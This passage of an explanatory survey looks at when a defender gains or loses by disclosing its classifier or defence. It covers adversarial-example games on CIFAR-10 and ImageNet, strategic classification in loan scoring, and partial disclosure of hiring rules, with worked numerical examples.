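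The payoffs also assume that the adversary alters every image. If most images are unaltered, the ordinary classifier's higher accuracy on them matters more. With the VNI-FGSM figures for ImageNet, a defender who expects attacks on fewer than about 13% of images should always use the ordinary classifier, and can announce this without increasing its error. Above that share, disclosure increases overall error. The increase peaks at 0.8 points when about 16% of images are attacks, then falls to 0.34 points when all of them are. The published figures could therefore understate the increase for some services.

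### When the adversary also chooses its method

A real adversary can choose its attack method as well as its surrogate. In Fenaux and colleagues' second game, the adversary chooses from 18 combinations of the two, while the defender still chooses between an ordinary and a hardened classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the adversary always uses VNI-FGSM with a hardened surrogate, the defender always uses a hardened classifier, and disclosure doesn't lower the defender's accuracy. On ImageNet, the adversary uses the same combination 95.82% of the time and otherwise uses OPS with an ordinary surrogate. The defender uses an ordinary classifier 11.73% of the time. Having to announce a fixed choice lowers its accuracy by 0.18 points, or nine images in 5,000.

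These figures are better estimates of the danger than the results for individual methods. For example, the 1.04-point loss on CIFAR-10 comes from AutoAttack, which a well-informed adversary would not use there because VNI-FGSM fools more of the hardened classifiers.

An adversary gains far more from knowing how to attack a hardened classifier than from knowing whether the defender has one. When Fenaux and colleagues limited the adversary to ordinary surrogate models, its payoff fell by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Many earlier tests of attack methods used only ordinary surrogates, so they made hardened classifiers look safer than they were.

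Those earlier tests also suggest that secrecy could help more than the equilibrium calculation implies. An adversary who followed them and attacked a hardened classifier with VNI-FGSM on an ordinary surrogate would lose 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet compared with one who knew it was hardened. But the adversary could avoid that mistake without a disclosure. On ImageNet, a hardened surrogate guarantees it at least 34.84 whatever the defender does, while an ordinary one guarantees only 30.01.

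Defenders would also struggle to hide whether a classifier is hardened if the adversary could see even a few results. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate fools an ordinary classifier about 86% of the time and a hardened one about 16% of the time. An adversary could submit three such images and guess that the classifier is ordinary if at least two fool it, and hardened otherwise. That guess would be right about nine times in ten. Fenaux and colleagues argue that defenders can largely prevent query-based attacks by limiting each user's queries, but few services could set the limit below three.

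### Announcing a choice or announcing the odds

In these games, the defender can announce only a fixed choice, which never helps the defender in a zero-sum game. The comparison could therefore show only that announcing hurts the defender or has no effect. Chance errors in the payoffs can make announcing look harmful when it has no effect, but they cannot make it look helpful. Fenaux and colleagues give no margins of error for the payoffs. On 5,000 images, the standard error of a single classifier's 36% error rate is about 0.7 percentage points, although comparing classifiers on the same images removes some of that uncertainty.

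The defender could instead publish its equilibrium probabilities, which include a 21.5% chance of using the ordinary classifier. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that publishing these probabilities neither helps nor hurts the defender in a zero-sum game. The defender therefore loses the 0.34 points by not choosing at random, or by revealing each random choice.

Fenaux and colleagues partly recognise this when they write that a transparent defender who keeps to a pure strategy gives up its alternatives. They recommend combining several defences and suggest, without testing it, that mixing very different ones might help more than mixing a hardened classifier with an ordinary one. A defender could also publish the odds of using each defence in such a mixture.

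Disclosure could help the defender if attacks took effort, as in the mail provider's game. Suppose an adversary will attack a CIFAR-10 classifier only if it expects to fool it at least half the time. The best of the nine methods fools an ordinary classifier 98% of the time, but none fools a hardened one more than 30% of the time on average. If the adversary would otherwise assume that the classifier was ordinary, a credible announcement that it was hardened would prevent the attack, a deterrent effect that a zero-sum model leaves out.

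### The claim about transparency in general

Fenaux and colleagues call their result "an indicator of the general trade-off between transparency and security". They reason that if revealing only that a defence exists can do harm, transparency in AI systems more broadly may conflict with security. Their games show that a harmless-looking fact can help an adversary, and they are careful to claim little more than that, writing that transparency "can be at odds with security".

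The broader conclusion needs more evidence. Against an adversary who chooses the best available method, the measured loss from disclosure was zero on one image set and 0.18 points on the other, and a published lottery would have avoided that loss. The payoffs also exclude possible benefits of disclosure, such as outside experts finding weaknesses that the defender can repair.

Larger disclosures could do much more harm. An adversary with a copy of the classifier would not need a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues mention Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that promote openness about defences, but the announcements the paper cites reveal the type of defence as well as its existence. Measuring the harm from that extra detail would require a different experiment, in which some adversaries knew the type of defence and others knew only that there was one.

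## Loan scoring when applicants must guess the rule

In the earlier games, the defender wanted to stop nearly everyone who changed their inputs. A lender faces a more mixed group. Some applicants who will never repay make their applications look stronger, but applicants who will repay also rearrange their credit cards because lenders reward it. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, distinguish opponents by what they want. An adversary in the strict sense gains from any mistake the classifier makes. Loan applicants all want approval, so their interests match the lender's only if they are qualified. Opponents' motives can greatly affect the damage. One hardened image classifier labelled 45.5% of images correctly against an adversary who gained from any wrong label, but an average of 69.9% against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each kind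 of image.

The usual model for a mixed group is strategic classification, in which people know the classifier and spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable verdict. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this in admissions, parents can stock their homes with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game is a poor model of admissions, because both sides gain when a good school admits a good student.

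### Raising the bar in advance

The lender publishes a rule f, which gives each application a verdict of +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). An applicant with natural features x submits Δ(x) instead, at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). The true class h(x) is +1 if the applicant will repay and −1 otherwise. It depends on the natural features, so altering an application makes nobody more creditworthy. The payoffs are

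- lender: Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)], the share of applicants it classifies correctly
- applicants: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Moving from refusal to acceptance raises the verdict from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so applicants whom the rule would refuse will bear any cost below 2 to be accepted.

Suppose applicants' natural credit scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only people above 0 will repay. Raising a score by 1 costs 1, and applicants will spend up to 2 to get a loan. If the lender publishes a bar of 0, everyone above −2 gets a loan, including the 47.7% of applicants who score between −2 and 0 and won't repay. If it publishes a bar of 2, everyone between 0 and 2 raises their score to 2, nobody below 0 does, and the lender makes no mistakes.

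Hardt and colleagues' main result extends this to applications with many features, provided that the cost is separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function g, and moving to an application with a higher value of g costs the applicant the difference. If s is the lowest value of g among the applications a rule accepts, every applicant whose natural application has a value above s − 2 will get in, by changing it if necessary. The lender can therefore replace any rule with a single threshold on g, set at s. The algorithm tries each threshold that the labelled examples suggest, counts the mistakes the lender would make if everyone above the threshold or less than 2 below it got in, and publishes the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

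With m examples, this rule's accuracy is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

2√(ln(m+1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

By this formula, getting within 10 percentage points with 95% probability takes about 400,000 examples, though such bounds tend to be very cautious. The guarantee holds even if the pattern separating good borrowers from bad ones is too complicated for any computer to learn efficiently, because the applicants' changes wipe out all the detail except g. But if the price of an application has little to do with creditworthiness, even the best published rule will not work well.

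Separable costs are also a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that they make changing one application into another free in at least one direction, for any two applications. If one applicant had a long credit history and heavy debts, and another had a short history and light debts, at least one of them could look like the other for free. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, including when a change costs the same in both directions.

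They tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed how much each change would hurt a spammer, assuming, for example, that removing links would hurt ten times as much as adding words. The algorithm beat an ordinary support vector machine once the simulated spammers gamed the classifier even a little, including when those guesses were wrong.

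Raising the bar makes qualified people spend more to be accepted. In the credit example, they spend an average of 1.22 to reach a bar of 2, which is 61% of what acceptance is worth to them, but would spend nothing if the bar were 0. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this average the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a lender cannot be more accurate than it would be with the ordinary bar without increasing the social burden.

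### Applicants who learn from other people's results

Hardt and colleagues, like Papernot, did not trust secrecy, but many lenders rely on it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues note that the scoring methods of FICO, Experian and Equifax are proprietary. Applicants respond by guessing how the scores work. Advice on raising a credit score is common online, and a campaign in Germany collected people's records to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA score.

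Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens to a lender who raises the bar as Hardt and colleagues recommend but keeps the rule secret. Each applicant sees the features of m other people and the rule's verdicts on them, trains a copy f̂ of the rule, and makes the best response to f̂. The lender applies f and expects people to behave as if they knew it. Its error is then

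err(f, f̂) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))]

where Δ_f̂(x) is the application that would be best if f̂ were the rule. The price of opacity is the extra error that comes from hiding the rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The lender should publish its rule if the price of opacity, the extra error caused by hiding the rule, is positive. This compares only publishing everything with publishing nothing, and Cohen and colleagues show that revealing part of a rule can be better than either.

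Two sets of people explain where the price comes from:

- the disagreement set, S = {x : f(x) ≠ f̂(x)}
- the enlargement set, E = {x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))}

S contains the natural applications that the rule and the guess classify differently, so it measures how good the guess is. E contains the people whose final verdict depends on whether the lender publishes the rule. E can be far larger than S because applicants change their applications only as much as they think they need to. They therefore gather just inside the boundary they believe in, where a small mistake about the boundary matters most.

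Ghalme and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a positive price, which amounts to

Pr(x in E) > 2 × err(f, f)

The set E, the people whose verdict changes when the lender hides its rule, has two parts. E⁺ contains those the lender classifies correctly only if it publishes the rule, and E⁻ contains those it classifies correctly only if it doesn't. Hiding the rule therefore raises the error rate by Pr(E⁺) − Pr(E⁻). The published rule misclassifies everyone in E⁻, so Pr(E⁻) can't exceed that rule's error rate, err(f, f). If Pr(E) is more than twice err(f, f), most of E must be in E⁺, and hiding the rule increases errors. For example, if the published rule would misclassify 5% of people, hiding it increases errors whenever secrecy changes the verdict for more than 10%.

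### A guess that is wrong by 0.1

In the credit example, only 2.3% of applicants naturally score above 2, so a cutoff of 2 works only because applicants raise their scores to reach it. Suppose the lender hides the cutoff and each applicant guesses 1.9 or 2.1.

| Natural score | Share of people | Bar published | Everyone guesses 1.9 | Everyone guesses 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 2.1 | 1.8% | accepted | accepted | accepted |
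| 2 to 2.1 | 0.5% | accepted | accepted | accepted after a needless change |
| 1.9 to 2 | 0.6% | accepted | refused, having changed nothing | accepted, having overpaid |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 43.1% | accepted | refused at 1.9 | accepted, having overpaid |
| 0 to 0.1 | 4.0% | accepted | refused at 1.9 | refused, having given up |
| −0.1 to 0 | 4.0% | refused | refused at 1.9 | refused |
| below −0.1 | 46.0% | refused | refused | refused |

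If applicants guess that the cutoff is 1.9, their guess misclassifies only 0.6% of natural scores, yet the lender wrongly refuses 47.7% of all applicants. Nearly all qualified applicants raise their scores to 1.9, just short of the actual cutoff. If they guess 2.1, the lender wrongly refuses only 4.0% of all applicants, those who think the cutoff is slightly out of reach. All other qualified applicants get loans, though most raise their scores by 0.1 more than they needed to.

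In the example Ghalme and colleagues give, the price of opacity (the extra error caused by hiding the rule) cannot exceed one half, because half the people are unqualified and refusing them is never a mistake. Their claim that the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 when scores are tightly bunched therefore can't be right for that example.

The large loss also depends on people aiming exactly at the bar they guess. A margin of 0.02 above the guess of 1.9 would help nobody, because it would still leave them below the real bar of 2. But if everyone who moved towards 1.9 went 0.2 further where they could, every qualified applicant below 1.9 would clear the real bar. The lender would then wrongly refuse only the 0.6% between 1.9 and 2, who think they have already passed.

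### Simulated scores and Prosper loans

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the same population, with each applicant learning from between 4 and 4,096 samples. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error by about 50 percentage points when applicants had very few samples. The increase fell to about 30 points at around 100 samples and stayed there, even though the guesses were by then very accurate. This may be because, as the table shows, a guess that is slightly too low adds almost 48 points of error however small the gap, so extra samples help only if they make low guesses rarer. In a related simulation with one feature, the increase was about 35 points roughly half the time and zero otherwise. It jumped with two features, then declined slowly as more were added and levelled off at around 150 features.

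They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The classifier used six features, including available credit, the size of the loan and the length of the applicant's credit history. When applicants knew the rule, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm was roughly 84% accurate, about the same as an ordinary classifier when nobody adapted. When applicants had to guess the rule from a few samples, the algorithm's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, and it did no better than if they had changed nothing. With 4,096 samples each, the loss was still about 4 points.

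With 128 samples, some applicants changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary. Leaving a margin helped less than in the one-score example, presumably because extra effort in the wrong direction is wasted. To close the gap, applicants needed about 1,000 samples and a margin worth 10% of the most they would spend.

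The loan requests were real, but the adaptation was simulated. The experiment used Prosper's own risk grades as the correct answers, counting B or better as creditworthy, so it measures agreement with Prosper's forecasts rather than with actual repayment. Applicants also learned from other people's unmodified features, whereas in practice they would usually see what others had submitted. If earlier applicants had clustered at the approval threshold, newcomers might find it sooner. Each applicant also guessed at a single, unchanging rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that secrecy can multiply the lender's mistakes when people learn from a series of past rules.

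### Who pays for the wrong guesses

When applicants had few samples from which to guess the hidden rule, it refused roughly half of the creditworthy Prosper applicants whom the published rule would have accepted. About half of the applicants in the data were creditworthy, so these refusals alone should have raised the lender's error rate by some 20 points. The measured increase was only 9 points, which implies that hiding the rule also kept out many applicants who deserved refusal. The overall error rate can therefore rise modestly even when many qualified applicants are refused.

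People who know few other borrowers lose the most. Ghalme and colleagues followed individual users in Prosper's social network, letting each learn from friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan with her true features, but all but one of her contacts had been refused, and she misjudged the rule so badly that her changes got her refused too. Another could have made the changes she needed but had too few contacts to realise it, so she didn't try. A third, whose contacts had mostly been refused, got her loan but changed her features needlessly.

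If the lender keeps its rule fixed, publishing it cannot make any applicant worse off, because each can then choose the best response to it. Applicants may still lose if the lender makes the rule stricter when it publishes. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a paper on ride-hailing, cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that disclosing an algorithm to strategic users often benefits the firm but not necessarily the users.

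### When only unqualified people adapt

Whether the price of opacity is an argument for publishing a detection rule depends on who is adapting. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the lender accepts everyone in the enlargement set if it publishes the rule and refuses all of them if it doesn't. Secrecy can turn acceptances into refusals but never the reverse, because anyone refused under the published rule had no acceptable application within their budget, and having to guess the rule wouldn't change that.

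It follows that E⁺ contains the qualified people in E, and E⁻ the unqualified ones:

price of opacity = Pr(qualified and in E) − Pr(unqualified and in E)

People who never adapt submit the same application under either policy, so they are never in E. If only unqualified people adapt, the first term is zero and the price cannot be positive. Choosing a better rule to publish doesn't change this, because the defender could hide that same rule and make no more mistakes with it. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion about uncertainty in general, that discouraging people from changing their features improves accuracy if most of those discouraged are unqualified and reduces it if most are qualified.

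Malware scanners are close to the case where only unqualified people adapt, since few developers of honest software study how to get past them. Spam filters are fairly close too, since honest senders barely changed their mail in Brückner and colleagues' equilibrium. Ghalme and colleagues' result therefore gives the operators of such detectors little reason to publish. At the other extreme are systems whose users want what the operator wants. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) includes these systems in a broader version of the model. If only qualified people adapt, hiding a rule can never reduce the error, according to the same formula.

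This argument covers a fixed rule and counts every mistake equally, so it does not apply to the mail provider that gained by announcing its odds. A defender can also publish for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as a legal duty.

### Rules that work better hidden

Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be negative even when qualified people adapt. In their simulation, which drew scores from two overlapping normal distributions centred at 0 and 1, it stayed well below zero even as applicants saw more samples and guessed better. They also report that a lender with a hidden rule can sometimes make fewer mistakes than one that publishes the best possible rule.

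The credit example shows how the sign can depend on where the lender has set the bar.

| Bar | Applicants' guess | Error if published | Error if hidden | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0% | 47.7% | +47.7 points |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 points |
| 0 | −0.1 | 47.7% | 0% | −47.7 points |
| 0 | 0.1 | 47.7% | 47.1% | −0.6 points |

With a bar of 2, the lender relies on qualified applicants moving up to it, so hiding the bar hurts the lender. A bar of 0 already accepts every qualified applicant, and only unqualified applicants need to move. Hiding that bar can only help the lender, though it helps very little if the unqualified applicants guess too high.

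Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who knows exactly how applicants will guess can learn a good rule even while keeping it secret. For instance, if applicants always guessed 0.1 too low, a lender with a secret bar of 0 would make no mistakes, and qualified applicants would spend nothing. But if they always guessed 0.1 too high, the same bar would wrongly approve nearly half of all applicants. A lender who publishes a bar of 2 has to predict only what applicants can afford, not what they will guess.

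## Hiring tests that reveal part of the rule

Employers often reveal part of their hiring rule, whereas Ghalme and colleagues' lender either published its whole rule or hid all of it. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that tells applicants its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. That takes little work for people who are already good at both, but may take too much for everyone else.

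In their model, the employer chooses its real rule h and announces a set Γ of possible rules. The set must be truthful, meaning that it contains h. Applicants see the set but have no idea how likely each rule is, which economists call ambiguity. That separates the model from a lottery with published odds. Applicants plan for the worst, so a person with natural features x chooses the x′ that maximises

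(the lowest verdict that any rule in Γ gives x′) − α × c(x, x′)

where α sets how heavily costs count. Verdicts are +1 or −1, so nobody will bear a cost above 2/α. A person makes a change only if the result would satisfy every rule in Γ. Hikri and Rosenfeld call the applications that every rule accepts the area of positivity. Anyone outside it moves to its nearest edge if that costs at most 2/α, and otherwise changes nothing. The employer then applies h.

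### Two possible tests

Suppose the job needs both skills, and applicants' scores on each are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10. Applicants are qualified if their two scores before preparation add up to at least 9. A day's preparation raises one score by 1, and nobody will prepare for more than three days. The employer has time for only one test, which will be on problem-solving with a pass mark of 6.

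| Problem-solving, algorithms | Qualified? | Employer names the test | Employer says it will be one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | yes | prepares for one day, passes | prepares for two days, passes |
| 7, 4 | yes | passes without preparing | prepares for two days needlessly, passes |
| 4, 2 | no | prepares for two days, passes | gives up, fails |
| 7, 1 | no | passes without preparing | passes without preparing |
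| 2, 9 | yes | gives up, fails | gives up, fails |

If the employer names the test, everyone with a problem-solving score of at least 3 passes, and the employer misjudges 25.5% of applicants. If it says only that the test will be one of the two, its error falls to 12%. It still misjudges unqualified people who are already good at problem-solving and qualified people who are too weak at it to catch up. It judges everyone who scores between 3 and 6 on problem-solving correctly, because these applicants consider both skills when deciding whether to prepare, and those who can reach 6 on both in three days are exactly those whose scores add up to 9 or more.

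No published pass mark for a single test does as well. The best is 7, which admits everyone above 4 and misjudges 24.5%. That is also the lowest error a single test could achieve if nobody prepared.

The advantage depends on applicants not knowing which test is real. Once the first interviewees tell other applicants which test it was, the error returns to 25.5%. The employer could change the test between rounds, but applicants would then start to learn how likely each test is.

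### How many rules to name

Adding a rule to the set can only shrink the area that every rule accepts, so at least as many people decide preparing isn't worth it. As in loan scoring, whether this helps depends on who gives up. Naming a second test mostly discouraged unqualified applicants. If the employer said nothing, applicants who plan for the worst case would have to consider every conceivable test, and nobody would prepare. The employer would then refuse everyone who naturally scores below 6 on problem-solving, and its error would be 28.5%, worse than if it had named the test. The best set therefore usually contains more than one rule but not all of them.

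What the employer is vague about also matters. If it names the skill but gives only a range for the pass mark, applicants prepare for the top of the range. Saying "between 5 and 7" when the real mark is 6 admits the same people as publishing a mark of 7. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove more generally that hiding only the threshold of a linear rule has the same effect on verdicts as making changes harder to make, and that it cannot raise accuracy above the best that a linear rule achieves when nobody adapts. A published linear rule has the same limit. Being vague about the weights can exceed it, because several straight boundaries together enclose a region with corners, and that region determines who prepares.

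Hikri and Rosenfeld also say it is known that adaptation can only lower the accuracy of any given published rule. The credit example with a bar of 2 contradicts this, but their argument relies only on the claim about the best rule.

Vagueness can raise the social burden on qualified people, which here is the average effort they would need to satisfy every rule in the set, even if that is more than they would be willing to make. With the pass mark held at 6, the burden in the interview example rises from 0.9 days to 1.8 when the employer names a second test. For a given rule, a larger set never lowers the burden. But an employer that is allowed to be vaguer may choose a different rule, which may be easier for qualified people to satisfy.

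### Trained rules and simulated people

Hikri and Rosenfeld trained the rule and the set of possible rules together. They first tested this on artificial data with two features, generated from three straight lines. An ordinary classifier was 62.9% accurate once people adapted, because unqualified people gamed it. A classifier trained to account for adaptation and then published reached 88.4%, and it erred only by rejecting qualified people. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three, with less burden on qualified people than under the published rule. Three rules suit data made from three lines, so these results reflect favourable conditions for vagueness.

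In a second test, the two groups overlapped, and the researchers gave the unqualified group a wider spread to bring out the effect. Accuracy rose as they allowed more rules, up to seven. The social burden first fell and then rose moderately, so applicants did best with moderate vagueness.

The third test used real survey records from Alabama, with simulated responses. The task was to predict whether a person had a job from seven features, including age and education. The system published a range for the weight of each feature instead of a list of rules, and the researchers varied how wide the ranges could be. As they allowed wider ranges, accuracy rose and then levelled off at about the point where the system stopped widening the ranges because doing so no longer helped.

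They compared this with a system that trained its rule for full publication and only afterwards made its announcement as vague as the limit allowed. That system's accuracy soon fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing because half the people in each sample had jobs. An organisation that already has a rule designed for publication could therefore do badly if it made the description vaguer. But when the limit was very tight, joint training did no better than the simpler system, probably because joint training is a harder problem to solve.

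The tests use real records but simulate people's behaviour. The cost function assigns a cost to changing any feature, even age, and everyone in the simulation plans for the worst case. The tests don't address how real applicants respond to a vague announcement.

### What the regulator does

An employer free to announce any set of rules could include its real rule and the exact opposite. No application satisfies both, so no applicant would change anything, even though the announcement was true. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore add a regulator, which limits the sets the employer can choose from. The regulator can cap the number of rules or the width of the ranges, or require every rule in the set to resemble the real one.

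Their training method also requires that preparing for any rule in the set raises a person's score under the real one. Taken strictly, this excludes an interview on two unrelated skills, since studying algorithms wouldn't raise a person's score on a problem-solving test.

Hikri and Rosenfeld recommend this mixture of limits and freedom over a simple duty to publish, but the mixture would be harder to enforce. Anyone can compare a published rule with the decisions it produces, while checking that a set is truthful requires someone to see the rule the employer has kept private.

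### Applicants who weigh the odds

The interview result depends on applicants planning for the worst. Suppose an unqualified applicant scores 5 on problem-solving and 2 on algorithms. Preparing for both tests would take five days, so an applicant who plans for the worst gives up. But an applicant who thinks the tests equally likely, and values a pass at three days' work, sees that one day on problem-solving gives a 50% chance of passing, which is worth a day and a half, and so prepares and passes.

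Cohen and colleagues model people of this second kind. All applicants start with the same probabilities π over the possible rules. The employer already has a fixed rule h and releases a set H that contains it, for example by listing the most important features or by stating that it ignores gender. Applicants drop the rules outside H and scale up the rest, so that a rule h′ in H now has probability π(h′)/π(H). Each then maximises

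(probability of passing with x′) − c(x, x′)

In one of their examples, scores run evenly from 0 to 2 and only people above 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score by 1 costs 1. The best bar to publish is 2, but everyone above 1 reaches it, so the employer is right about only 55% of applicants. Now suppose the bar is 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. If the employer confirms only that it is one of these, unqualified applicants who prepare stop at 1.8, because going on to 2 would cost 0.2 and raise their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. Qualified applicants are less than 0.1 short of 2, so they go on to 2, and the employer makes no mistakes.

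The employer's accuracy disadvantages the 45% of applicants who start between 0.9 and 1.8. They spend an average of 0.45 each to reach a bar the employer never used, and it rejects them all. The employer's statement was true, but it worked only because applicants thought the wrong bar was probably the real one.

The example compares partial release with full publication, but the employer could have done equally well by saying nothing, since applicants already had only those two bars in mind. Cohen and colleagues also give a case in which partial release beats both full publication and saying nothing. Half the applicants are unqualified and score 0, and half are qualified and score 0.4. The real bar is 0.5, but applicants think it could also be 0.1 or 0.7.

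| The employer says | Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20%, 10%, 70% | go to 0.7, pass | go to 0.7, pass | 50% |
| it isn't 0.7 | 67%, 33%, 0% | go to 0.1, fail | go to 0.5, pass | 100% |
| it is 0.5 | 0%, 100%, 0% | go to 0.5, pass | go to 0.5, pass | 50% |

Ruling out the high bar makes applicants think the low one is likely. Unqualified applicants then aim only for the low bar. Qualified applicants have already passed it, and they add the last 0.1 to be safe.

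In both examples, the employer could also have avoided all mistakes by publishing a higher bar, if higher scores were possible. In the first example, a bar of 2.9 would admit exactly the people above 1.9. Partial release is therefore most useful when an employer cannot change its rule, perhaps because the test has a maximum score or because the employer buys the scoring from someone else.

The best release also depends on which mistakes matter more. Cohen and colleagues prove two results for tests with a single score, where the actual passing mark is at or above the level that makes someone qualified. An employer that publishes the full rule rejects the fewest qualified people, whatever applicants believe beforehand. An employer that releases nothing accepts no more unqualified people than it would under full publication, but it may accept even fewer with a partial release. An employer short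 of candidates therefore has a reason to publish the full rule, while one that fears bad hires may prefer to withhold some or all of it.

### Working out what to say

With n possible rules, an employer can choose among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that include the true rule. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best set to release is NP-hard when applicants' beliefs can take any form, even if each applicant is described by a single score.

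The proof uses possible bars so high that no relevant applicant would try to reach them. Including such a bar in the release lowers the probability applicants give the real bar, which reduces how much they will spend to reach it. In the proof's example, accuracy is perfect only if applicants give the real bar a probability of exactly 2/3. The employer therefore has to find high bars whose probabilities add up to exactly the right amount, and picking numbers that add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem.

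The problem is manageable when applicants have simpler beliefs about the bar. If they consider all n possible bars equally likely, an algorithm finds the best release in a number of steps proportional to n³. If they think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval, a formula gives the best release. When the employer announces a narrower interval, less than 1 wide, and passing is again worth 1, everyone who starts less than 1 below the top of that interval moves to the top, so only the top affects who passes. If people above 1 are qualified and the real bar is 1.5, the employer should announce an interval that ends at 2, such as 1.4 to 2. The people who prepare are then exactly the qualified ones, as if the employer had published a bar of 2.

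Deciding which rules to try to satisfy is also hard for applicants. If there are many possible rules, they may have to consider a huge number of combinations, even with only two features. The problem is easier if the rules are linear and use few features. If studying for one test also helps with the others, a fast method finds a nearly optimal choice. Both models assume that applicants find their best response, which is doubtful for people working without a computer.

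### Publishing a feature that anyone can fake

The discussion so far has assumed that preparation changes the verdict on applicants without making them more qualified. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, an employer judges applicants on two kinds of feature. Causal features, such as training, make people better at the job. Correlational features tend to accompany ability, but acquiring them doesn't improve anyone's work. The usual argument for secrecy is that applicants would fake the correlational features and ruin their value. Wang and colleagues accept that this would happen, but find that the employer still gains from publishing its rule under many conditions.

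Suppose, for example, that half the applicants are able, and that 80% of able applicants list chess among their hobbies, compared with 20% of the others. The job is worth 6 to an applicant. A relevant course costs able applicants 4 and costs the others 8 because they find it harder. While the rule is secret, the employer hires people who list chess and is right about 80% of applicants. Nobody takes the course. An able applicant already has an 80% chance of the job, so even if the course made it certain, it would add only 1.2 in value for a cost of 4.

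If the employer publishes its rule, this is what follows:

- Everyone lists chess, because doing so costs nothing.
- Chess no longer distinguishes the two groups, so the employer relies on the course.
- Able applicants take the course, since 6 is more than 4, and the others don't, since 6 is less than 8.
- The employer now hires only able people, and the course has made them better at the job.

The employer gains because applicants made the correlational feature useless by faking it. While the feature still worked, able applicants had too little reason to train. Wang and colleagues find that publishing can help even if the secret rule gets most of its predictive power from correlational features and applicants can fake them with almost no effort. In some cases the published rule predicts performance better than the secret one did. In the chess example, if the hobby identified able people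 perfectly, publishing could not improve prediction, and the employer would benefit only from the training.

In this example, publishing the rule helps the employer but leaves applicants worse off. Able people received 4.8 on average under secrecy and receive 2 after publication, because they all get the job but have to buy the course first. The others had received 1.2 on average, because some were hired by mistake, and now receive nothing. Wang and colleagues find conditions like these, in which the employer gains and applicants lose, and others in which both sides can gain. Transparency laws usually aim to protect the people an algorithm evaluates, but under the first set of conditions they could harm those people.

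The result holds only if able people can acquire a causal feature more easily than others can, and the employer knows which of its features are causal. A model trained on past hires finds both causal and non-causal correlations without distinguishing between them. In a summary of the research, Carnegie Mellon University adds that firms may have other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition, which the study did not address.

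### Beliefs that fit an adversary

The three models disagree partly because they assume different things about what people believe.

| | What people believe when the rule isn't fully public | How they respond | When holding something back helps the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikri and Rosenfeld | the rule is one of a known set, with no odds | change only if every rule in the set would accept them | it discourages mainly unqualified people |
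| Cohen and colleagues | each possible rule has a probability, the same for everyone | weigh the chance of passing against the cost | unqualified people aim too low or give up |
| Wang and colleagues | they don't know which correlational feature counts | leave that feature alone | the hidden feature is worth more than the training that publication would bring |

It is reasonable to assume that someone with one interview and a career at stake will plan for the worst case. Hikri and Rosenfeld limit this assumption to people who would work to guarantee a good result rather than trust to luck. It doesn't fit a determined adversary such as a spammer, who doesn't need every message to get through and so will try a disguise that works against only one of the possible filters. Vagueness about the rule probably won't make such an adversary give up.

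The assumption that people weigh the odds fits adversaries better, since spammers and fraudsters do compare likely gains with costs. But Cohen and colleagues give each person a single attempt and no feedback. In their example with three possible bars, an adversary who could submit test cases would need at most two to find the real one, and the benefit of the partial release would disappear. Partial disclosure therefore needs the same protection from probing as a secret filter. The best release also depends closely on the adversary's beliefs, which are unlikely to match anyone else's.

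Wang and colleagues' argument fails at a different step for spam filters. Training cannot turn a spammer into an honest sender, so a filter cannot gain from better behaviour by the people it is meant to stop. It could still sort senders more accurately if honest ones could prove themselves in a way that spammers could not feasibly copy, such as verifying their identity. Publishing a weak signal would then push honest senders towards the stronger one. If honest senders have no such option, publishing the weak signal only reveals it to spammers.

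## Admission rules revised every round

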